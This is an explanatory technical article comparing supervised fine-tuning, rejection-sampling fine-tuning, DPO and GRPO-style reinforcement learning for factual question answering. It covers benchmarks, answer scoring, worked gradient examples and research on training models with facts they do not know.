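# Reinforcement learning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning for factual question answering

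## Factual questions and what training can change

Supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning are ways to train a language model further after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers use them to shape how a model converses, writes code or works through mathematics. Researchers have also applied them to the narrower task of getting a model to answer short factual questions correctly more often.

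A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a distribution over possible answers to any question. Greedy decoding produces an answer by taking the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

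*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 40% to The Stone Roses and 10% to Oasis, and spreads the rest thinly over other names (these numbers are invented). Greedy decoding returns The Stone Roses every time, although one sample in ten is right. Training can fix this error just by moving probability from The Stone Roses to Oasis, without teaching the model the fact.

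The answer a model gives most often is still, on average, the one most likely to be correct. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked models each question 100 times and found that answers that came up more often were more often correct.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

A model may be marked wrong on a factual question because it never learned the fact, because the question didn't bring out a fact stored in its parameters, or because it gave the right answer in a form the scorer rejects.

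Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways to separate missing facts from facts that are hard to retrieve. They first gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses on either task were correct. They then asked four questions without the passage, two in the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two in reverse (who first played there?). They counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four.

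GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when they didn't reason first. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded with one success out of two but as recalled only with four out of four. However, most models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, and no worse when they could pick it from a list, which is further evidence that they had encoded the facts.

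Smaller models are missing more facts. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Missing facts therefore probably explain a good part of the errors at 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used for their main training experiments in *Beyond Reasoning*.

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never encoded the fact or because it fails to retrieve it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested models on 4,000 questions about little-known subjects. Accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters and only 19% for the much larger GPT-3 davinci-003, and they concluded that scale does little to help models memorize rare facts. But their test could not distinguish missing facts from unretrieved ones. Calderon and colleagues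 found that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. The encoding gap was much wider in small models, so missing facts may still explain their errors on rare subjects.

Training affects each of these causes differently. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs can teach a model a missing fact if the fact is in those pairs, but it doesn't teach unrelated facts needed for the test questions. If accuracy rises on test questions whose facts were not in those pairs, the model has probably become better at retrieving facts it already knew, giving answers in an acceptable form, or guessing. Guessing is not negligible, since Mallen and colleagues noticed that models often answered "red" when asked for a colour.

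### Answering with and without search

In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and must rely on parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its parameters. Other setups let the model search or include retrieved text in the prompt.

Retrieval helps, though not always. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 davinci-003 one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph per question, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. The paragraph changed the model's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. For example, the model correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black* without retrieval, but answered "Noel Black" when given a retrieved paragraph about a director of that name.

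Models can score much higher with current search tools than without them. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores with tools on questions where the best model without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 55.3%. A result from one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Four sets of questions

Four benchmarks recur in the training experiments.

- **Natural Questions** consists of real queries that people typed into Google, for which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, had annotators look for answers on Wikipedia pages. One example is "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" (jet-black). Such questions often have several acceptable answers.
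- **TriviaQA**, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has about 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" (Egypt).
- **PopQA**, by Mallen and colleagues, has 14,000 questions, which they generated by putting entries from the database Wikidata into 16 templates. It deliberately includes obscure subjects: "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" (Sarajevo).
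- **SimpleQA**, by Wei and colleagues, has 4,326 questions with a single short answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong.

The benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. Before Yang and colleagues trained it further, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA. Haas and colleagues consider TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated for the strongest models, but a model of this size still has plenty of room to improve on them.

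The answer keys contain errors too. Wei and colleagues estimated SimpleQA's error rate at around 3%. Haas and colleagues later cut the set to 1,000 questions, mostly to remove near-duplicates (119 questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities), respect publishers' wishes and balance topics. Late in that process, they checked for ambiguity and conflicting sources and removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions. That is about 12%, but by then they had favoured questions that several models got wrong, and such questions tend to have more bad labels.

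### Scoring an answer

Exact match, the oldest common scorer, counts a model's answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Many benchmarks list several references per question; TriviaQA, for example, accepts Wikipedia's alternative names. PopQA uses a looser rule: the answer only has to contain one of the references.

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. In one example from Wei and colleagues' instructions to their judge, the question is which city OpenAI has its headquarters in, the reference is "San Francisco, California", and the model answers "San Francisco". Exact match would mark this answer wrong because the strings differ, but the instructions count it as correct because the question is only about the city.

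The effect on whole benchmarks can be large. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on 301 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark. It scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. When they added 64 sample questions and answers to the prompt, exact match rose by 21 points to 33.9%, while human-judged accuracy rose by about 4 points to 75.8%. Most of the exact-match gain came from changes in the form of the answers, and fine-tuning on short reference answers could easily produce a similarly misleading gain.

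The grading method can also change how systems rank. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), string matching ranked Bing Chat above GPT-4 on Natural Questions, but human graders ranked GPT-4 higher. On TriviaQA, the two methods ranked all five systems in the same order, perhaps because TriviaQA lists more alternative names for its answers.

Model judges also make mistakes. In a test by Kamalloo and colleagues, InstructGPT accepted 30 answers that people had rejected, most likely because it missed errors in long, fluent answers. GPT-4 accepted only 9. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same responses ten times. The responses whose grades varied most included correct answers with extra information, hedged answers, and numbers close to the reference, such as 180 stars per hour instead of 200.

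Yang and colleagues checked their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, against people on 200 answers, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after. The judge agreed with people on 92% of them and never accepted an answer that people rejected. It rejected 16 answers that people accepted, 11 from before training and 5 from after. As a result, the number of correct answers out of 100 rose from 45 to 59 by the judge's count, but from 56 to 64 by the human count. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from answers becoming easier to grade, though the samples are too small to be sure.

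The scorer can also affect training, since reinforcement learning rewards whatever the scorer accepts. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions with a judge supplying the reward, accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. With exact match as the reward, it reached only 32%. They attribute the difference to exact match not rewarding correct answers that were worded differently.

Accuracy on a single answer also doesn't show how much probability the right answer has. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In the invented Oasis example, each sample has a 10% chance of being right, so 16 samples have about an 81% chance of including the right answer, while greedy decoding always fails. A related measure, accessibility, is how often the correct answer appears among repeated samples from the model before training. Both measures can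 mislead when only a few answers are plausible, because enough samples will include the right one by luck.

Finally, a model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Because models can abstain, accuracy alone does not determine the hallucination rate, the share of questions that get a wrong answer. On SimpleQA in 2024, GPT-4o had both a higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o was right on 38.2% of questions, wrong on 60.8% and abstained on 1%, while Claude was right on 28.9%, wrong on 36.1% and abstained on 35%.

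Which of the two is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, Claude scores higher. With a penalty of nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

### Two distinctions and four methods

The training methods can be classified by two distinctions. The first is where the training answers come from. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the model. On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model, while off-policy data come from people, another model, or an earlier version of the same model.

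Training methods also differ in how they treat wrong answers. Positive-only feedback raises the probability of correct answers and discards wrong ones, while contrastive feedback raises the probability of some answers and explicitly lowers that of others for the same question. Lambert's (2026) textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly distinguishes imitating a specific text token by token from learning what is better and what to avoid at the level of whole responses.

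Yang and colleagues place the four methods on these two axes:

| | Positive-only feedback | Contrastive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-policy data** | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): imitate the given reference answers | Direct preference optimization (DPO): favour the preferred answer over the rejected one in prepared pairs |
| **On-policy data** | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT): sample answers, keep the correct ones and imitate those | Reinforcement learning, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): sample several answers, raise the better ones and lower the worse ones |

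For the Boardwalk question, SFT trains on "Oasis" because the dataset gives that answer. RFT might sample five answers from the model and train on "Oasis" if it appears. At 10% per sample, this happens about 41% of the time, and otherwise the question drops out of that round. DPO trains on a supplied pair, with "Oasis" preferred and "The Stone Roses" rejected. Reinforcement learning also samples answers from the model, but it uses both right and wrong answers when both appear.

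The cells describe common practice, which can vary. Static RFT samples only once, from the starting model, so its data become off-policy as soon as the model changes. Iterated RFT samples again from the updated model, so it belongs more firmly in the on-policy row. DPO moves towards that row if it keeps training on new pairs built from the current model's answers.

Real experiments also tend to change more than one thing at once. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, iterated RFT and reinforcement learning differed in more than their use of wrong answers. Both drew five answers per question, but RFT trained on at most one correct answer per question and collected new samples only between passes over the data, for up to 15 rounds. Reinforcement learning used all five answers, ran for eight passes and included a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

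Comparing SFT with RFT has a similar problem, because RFT changes both the source of the answers and the set of questions, dropping those on which every sample fails. The DPO arm mixed two sources, with preferred answers from the dataset and rejected answers drawn from the starting model's own most frequent errors. SFT and reinforcement learning are at opposite corners of the table, so a difference between those two alone could come from fresh samples, wrong answers or some detail of the set-up.

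## How the four methods update a model

Supervised fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO change a model through the same kind of step. The trainer takes an answer, calculates how small changes to the model's parameters would affect that answer's probability, and adjusts the parameters to raise or lower that probability. The methods differ in where the answers come from and in how strongly they raise or lower each answer's probability.

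Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, wrote this as a single formula. Let x be a question, y an answer, and π(y | x) the probability that the current model gives y when asked x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Each method moves the parameters along

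average of c(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The average runs over questions and answers from the method's data source. The coefficient c(x, y) is positive for answers the method makes more likely, negative for answers it makes less likely and zero for answers it ignores. Shao and colleagues also divide each answer's gradient by its number of tokens and let the coefficient vary from token to token, but neither makes a difference when answers are one token long.

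### A question with five possible answers

This example is a simplified version of the Boardwalk question, with new invented numbers. The model can give only five answers, each one token long: The Stone Roses (probability 0.50), Happy Mondays (0.20), The Smiths (0.15), Oasis (0.10) and Joy Division (0.05). Oasis is correct.

A model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one per token. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total, so the probabilities sum to one. A gradient step to increase an answer's log-probability raises that answer's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The example treats the logits as if the trainer could adjust them directly. In a real model they depend on billions of shared parameters, so training on one question also shifts the model's answers to others.

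### SFT and RFT

SFT maximizes the average of log π(y | x) over the reference answers in a dataset. Its coefficient is always 1. For the Boardwalk question, one step with a step size of one, which is much larger than a real step, raises the logit of Oasis by 0.90 and lowers that of The Stone Roses by 0.50, Happy Mondays by 0.20, The Smiths by 0.15 and Joy Division by 0.05. The probability of Oasis rises from 0.10 to 0.28, and that of The Stone Roses falls from 0.50 to 0.34. The Stone Roses becomes less likely because the probabilities have to sum to one, even though nothing in the training data marks it as wrong.

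RFT replaces the reference answers with sampled ones. Let R(y) be 1 if the scorer accepts the answer y and 0 if not. RFT maximizes the average of R(y) · log π(y | x), so its coefficient is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Static RFT draws all its samples from the starting model, π₀.

If Oasis appears among five samples and RFT keeps one copy, the step is the same as in SFT. If Oasis doesn't appear, static RFT never trains on the question, while iterated RFT samples it again every round. This difference matters most for hard questions. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, five samples include it 5% of the time, but 15 rounds of five samples include it at least once 53% of the time, even if the model doesn't improve between rounds.

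With one-token answers, RFT differs from SFT only in which questions it trains on and how often. If answers are longer, RFT also trains the model on its own wording, and on its own reasoning if it reasons before answering.

Shao and colleagues compared static RFT with a version that samples from the current model throughout training, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The two scored about the same early on, but the version that samples from the current model did clearly better later. This is expected if staleness matters, because the current model is identical to the starting model at first and then moves away from it.

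### DPO

DPO comes from an objective that much of reinforcement learning also uses, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current model π from the starting model π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the current model's answers. It measures how far the model has moved from the starting model, and a larger β penalizes that movement more strongly.

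This problem has an exact solution, from which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, derive DPO as follows. The best model π* is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If Oasis earns a reward of 1 and the other answers earn 0, the best model gives Oasis a probability of 0.23 when β is 1, and more than 0.999 when β is 0.1. For real text, however, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute.

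DPO avoids this sum by using pairs. Solving the equation for the reward gives R = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z, and Z is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO then assumes that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Putting these together, DPO maximizes the average of log σ(βm), where

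m = log π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)

The margin m is how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer, compared with the rejected one, since training began. The preferred answer gets the coefficient +β · σ(−βm) and the rejected answer gets the same amount with a minus sign. (Shao and colleagues average the log-ratios over tokens; standard DPO adds them up.)

At the first step the model equals the starting model, so m is 0 and the coefficients are +β/2 and −β/2. With β = 0.1 and Oasis preferred to The Stone Roses, this step raises the logit of Oasis by 0.05, lowers that of The Stone Roses by 0.05 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probability of Oasis rises to 0.107 and that of The Stone Roses falls to 0.485. About half of the probability lost by The Stone Roses goes to the three other wrong answers, because the pair contains no information about them.

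The coefficients shrink slowly, and are still at 90% of their initial value when the probability of Oasis has reached 0.30 and that of The Stone Roses has fallen to 0.20. Because the objective depends only on the probability of one answer relative to the other, it can improve while both probabilities fall, which does happen with longer answers.

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of the answers the model samples. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this average is p, the probability that the model answers correctly. REINFORCE, the oldest method of this kind for models that sample their answers, uses an answer's reward R as the coefficient on the gradient of that answer's log-probability. Most versions first subtract a baseline b from the reward. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage.

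Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the baseline. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose five rollouts on the Boardwalk question give Oasis once, The Stone Roses three times and Happy Mondays once. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so Oasis gets an advantage of +2.0 and each wrong rollout gets −0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size gives advantages of about +1.8 and −0.45. With advantages of +2.0 and −0.5, the update averaged over the five rollouts raises the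 logit of Oasis by 0.4 and lowers The Stone Roses by 0.3 and Happy Mondays by 0.1.

If all five rollouts are wrong, or all five are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. GRPO therefore penalizes wrong answers only when the group also contains a right one. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proves that, with 0/1 rewards, a model that always gives the same wrong answer doesn't become less likely to give it.

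The table shows the probabilities after one step of size one from the same starting point. Trainers choose a separate learning rate for each method, so only the directions of the changes are comparable across methods.

| | Oasis | The Stone Roses | The other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| SFT, or RFT if Oasis appears | 0.276 | 0.341 | 0.383 |
| DPO, with β = 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.485 | 0.408 |
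| GRPO, one rollout in five correct | 0.166 | 0.411 | 0.423 |
| RFT or GRPO, no rollout correct | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 |

Sampling is slow, so trainers often make several updates with the same rollouts. PPO and GRPO limit how far these updates can go. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when the model sampled it to get a ratio ρ, and replace ρ · A with the smaller of ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A, where "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, these rollouts stop pushing the probability of Oasis up once it has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, and stop pushing that of The Stone Roses down once it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40. Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of rollouts, so ρ was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

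GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty from its objective, which adds β · (π₀/π − 1) to each token's coefficient. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. If Oasis had become twice as likely since training began, the penalty would lower its coefficient by 0.02, which is very small compared with an advantage of +2.0. The penalty matters more when training has changed the model a lot or when the advantages are zero.

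### Fresh samples and negative gradients

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates on-policy sampling from the "negative gradient", its term for giving some answers a negative coefficient. Comparisons of these methods often mix the two together. They correspond to the rows and columns of the earlier table of methods.

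They tested methods with both properties, one or neither on small artificial problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale chat training. Methods with either property generally did better than training that only raised the likelihood of good answers in a fixed dataset, and methods with both did better still. The advantage was largest when the best answers were improbable under the starting model. Plain supervised training could work well when those answers were already probable.

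This seems to favour contrastive feedback for a question like the Boardwalk one, where the right answer has only a tenth of the probability. But their full-scale experiments used preferences between chat responses rather than short facts. A later experiment tests contrast on short facts more directly. There is also a mathematical reason to expect the negative gradient to help less when the samples are fresh.

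### Why a baseline doesn't change the average update

Consider a method that samples an answer from the current model and uses R(y) − b as its coefficient. Its average update is the sum over all answers of

π(y | x) · (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Because π · ∇ log π equals ∇π, the average update is the gradient of the sum of R(y) · π(y | x), minus b times the gradient of the sum of π(y | x). The first sum is p, the probability of a correct answer. The second is the total probability of all answers, which is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The average update is therefore ∇p for any baseline b.

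Williams proved this in 1992, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) sets out the proof in a few lines. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the sampled answer. The group mean depends on it slightly, because it includes that answer's own reward, but Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this only shrinks the update, to 4/5 of its size for groups of five. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which separately changes how much each question counts.

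With a baseline of zero, correct answers get a coefficient of 1 and wrong answers get 0, so the feedback is positive-only. This is RFT with fresh samples and every correct sample kept. A baseline between 0 and 1 makes the feedback contrastive by giving wrong answers a negative coefficient, but the average update is the same.

In the Boardwalk question, the model samples Oasis 10% of the time. Without a baseline, each of these samples raises the logit for Oasis by 0.90, so the average change is +0.09. With a baseline of 0.1, samples of Oasis contribute +0.081 to the average change and samples of wrong answers contribute +0.009, so the total is still +0.09. The average change in the logit for The Stone Roses is −0.05 in both cases.

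In general, wrong answers supply a share b of the average update. If the baseline b equals p, they supply half of it on a question that the model gets right half the time, 10% at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01. Their share is small on hard questions because pushing down one wrong answer raises all the others, most of which are also wrong, so the effects of the wrong samples largely cancel. This happens even though subtracting the mean gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out. In the group of five, the +2.0 for Oasis balances the four wrong answers' −0.5 each.

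The baseline does change the variance, which is how much the update differs from one sample to the next. On the Boardwalk question, the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the five logits, is 0.101 without a baseline and 0.086 with a baseline of 0.1. Han and Hu's formula for the best baseline gives 0.17 here, which lowers the variance to 0.083.

A baseline equal to the average reward can also make the update noisier. For an easy question with two possible answers, where the right one has a probability of 0.90, the update's variance is 0.002 without a baseline but 0.115 with a baseline of 0.9, because the rare wrong sample produces a very large update. Contrast with fresh samples may therefore make learning steadier or less steady, depending on the question, but it doesn't change the average update's direction.

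### How much each question counts

Methods whose average updates point in the same direction on one question can still weight questions differently. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that for a wide class of methods with 0/1 rewards, the average update on a question is w(p) · ∇p, where p is the model's probability of answering that question correctly and the weight w(p) depends only on p.

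For plain policy gradient (REINFORCE with or without a fixed baseline), the weight is always 1. For SFT it is 1/p, since the gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p. This assumes there is only one correct wording. If there are several, SFT raises the probability of the one in the dataset, possibly at the expense of the others. For RFT that draws five fresh samples and keeps one correct answer, the weight is the chance that at least one sample is correct, 1 − (1 − p)⁵, divided by p. The GRPO weight is the average of its advantages over the possible numbers of correct answers among the other four rollouts.

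| Weight on a question | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, groups of five | 1.72 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| RFT, one correct answer kept out of five samples | 1.94 | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| SFT | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row. With groups of five, GRPO is close to plain policy gradient and weights a question at 1% only 15% more than one at 50%. In very large groups, the GRPO weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2, 3.3 and 10 for the three questions. Small groups can't reach such values. In a group of five, for example, the advantage of a correct rollout is at most 2.

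The size of an update depends on ∇p as well as the weight, and ∇p is small when p is small. In the simple logit model, the average update to the right answer's logit is w(p) · p · (1 − p). As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, this update falls from 0.25 to 0.01 for plain policy gradient, from 0.43 to 0.02 for GRPO and from 0.48 to 0.05 for RFT. For SFT it rises from 0.50 to 0.99. SFT therefore makes its largest updates on the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability, including facts that it may never have learned, while the methods that sample from the model barely change the logits of those answers.

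GRPO and RFT therefore differ in how they weight questions as well as in whether they use wrong answers. Relative to a question the model answers correctly 50% of the time, a question it answers correctly 1% of the time gets about 2.2 times as much weight under RFT with one kept answer as under GRPO. If one method does better on hard questions, the cause may be this weighting rather than the use of wrong answers.

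Researchers disagree about how much the weighting matters. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any weighting over plain policy gradient. They point out that all of these objectives have the same best solution in a flexible enough model, which is to answer every question correctly every time. They expect the best choice to vary by task.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents evidence that the choice can matter a lot. Its method, MaxRL, gives questions nearly the same weights as RFT with one kept answer, but also subtracts a baseline, which makes it contrastive. In an image classification test, plain policy gradient made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image. MaxRL did much better and came close to ordinary likelihood training as the number of samples grew. On mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per question and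 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks.

These results show that the weighting matters in practice, because models don't reach the shared best solution quickly. But the results may not apply to factual questions, where a rare correct answer may just be a lucky guess, whereas a rare correct solution to a mathematics problem often contains a method worth reinforcing.

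### Where the equivalence fails

The proof assumes that the samples come from the current model. Suppose training has moved the Boardwalk question to 0.30 for Oasis and 0.30 for The Stone Roses, with the other answers unchanged, but the rollouts still come from the starting model. Without a baseline, the average update now raises the logit of Oasis by 0.07 and lowers that of The Stone Roses by 0.03. With a baseline of 0.1, the changes are +0.09 and −0.05, because the baseline also pushes the model away from answers that the starting model favoured. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that, conversely, lowering the baseline on stale samples is equivalent to partly training the model to imitate the one that produced them.

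Wrong answers can therefore change the average direction of the update in DPO on fixed pairs, and could do so in any method that reuses old samples. Making several updates on the same rollouts also has this effect, because only the first uses fresh samples.

A standard remedy is to multiply each sample's coefficient by an importance weight, the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the model that produced it. This restores the equivalence exactly. But an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, note that the variance of this weight typically grows exponentially with length. The variance is a serious problem when a thousand tokens of reasoning precede the answer, though a small one when the model outputs only a band's name.

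Cao and colleagues also ask when a method that uses stale data would leave an already optimal model unchanged, as any sensible method should. They prove that there are only two ways to do this within the broad class of methods they study. One is to apply importance weights to whole answers. The other is to use a KL penalty with one specific baseline, which is no longer a free choice when the data is stale. The average penalized reward of the samples can serve as this baseline.

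Clipping importance weights also breaks the equivalence. Trainers cap the weights to keep a few samples from dominating, but Han and Hu show that adding a constant to every reward then changes the average update. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), the choice of baseline can then either keep the model close to the one that produced the samples or make its answers more deterministic.

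Even newly generated rollouts may not be fully on-policy. Large training systems often use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The equivalence is a good approximation for a method that makes one update per batch of new rollouts, and it gets worse as the samples get older.

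### Why online training can beat offline training on the same data

One way to train a model on human preferences is to run DPO directly on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. Another is to train a reward model on the same dataset, use it to score new answers from the current model, and train the current model on those scores. The second approach adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model learns only from the dataset and the new answers come from the current model.

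*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches produce the same model under idealized conditions. The main condition is that reward models and language models can express the same set of preferences; the proof also assumes perfect optimization. In practice, online training usually produces a better model.

The paper tests this by training models to summarize posts, using the same DPO loss, preference data and starting model for offline and online DPO. In online DPO, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the training pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, offline DPO won 49.7% of the comparisons and online DPO won 56.1%. A second pass of offline training raised the offline win rate only to 52.2%, so the number of training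 steps doesn't explain the gap.

The paper's preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. If a simple rule separates good summaries from bad ones, a reward model can learn that rule from relatively little data. Online training then searches only the language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training searches all language models. With limited data, the narrower search is more likely to find a good model.

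This advantage probably doesn't extend to short factual questions. Without an answer key, judging whether Oasis made its debut at the Boardwalk takes roughly the same knowledge as naming the band that did, so a reward model may have no simpler rule to learn. When the judge has an answer key, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, it doesn't need to learn the facts, but SFT can then use the same correct answers. If reinforcement learning still does better, the more likely reasons are that it trains on the model's own answers and puts less weight on facts the model can barely produce.

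## Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model does and does not know

SFT makes its largest updates on the answers to which a model assigns the lowest probability, so researchers have asked whether training on facts the model does not know worsens its answers to other questions.

### Schulman's argument

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that SFT can teach a model to make up answers. According to a summary by the news site The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. If the model already knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, training on that answer teaches it to report what it knows. But if it is trained to name the Han Solo spin-off film and has never come across the answer, *Solo*, it learns to answer without knowing, even though the reference answer is correct.

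People who write training answers usually can't tell which facts the model knows. The same problem arises when another model writes the answers, and Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to make things up more often.

SFT can also teach a model how to express uncertainty, but Schulman argued that teaching it when to do so requires reinforcement learning. If the reward penalizes wrong answers, as in the scoring rule that Wei and colleagues suggest, a model gets a higher expected reward by abstaining when its chance of being right is low enough. But if wrong answers and abstentions both receive a reward of 0, guessing can't lower the reward, so reinforcement learning encourages guessing too.

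### Sorting questions by what the model can already answer

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona et al., 2024) tested how training a model on facts it does not know affects it. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as "Where was [person] born?"

They asked the model each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions with answers. For each prompt they collected one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

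| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

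About a third of the questions were unknown. These categories describe what the model can produce, not exactly what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues might count some "unknown" facts as encoded but not recalled. Some weakly known facts may be lucky guesses, since the model also suggested that Scott McGrew was a film director, an actor and a musician. Still, the unknown label was largely reliable, since none of the models that Gekhman and colleagues later trained on a single category or on the natural mix got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

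### What happens as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share that were unknown to the model, keeping the mix of question types constant. They trained for 50 epochs (passes over the data), by which point each model answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so differences in test accuracy mostly reflect how well each model used facts it already had.

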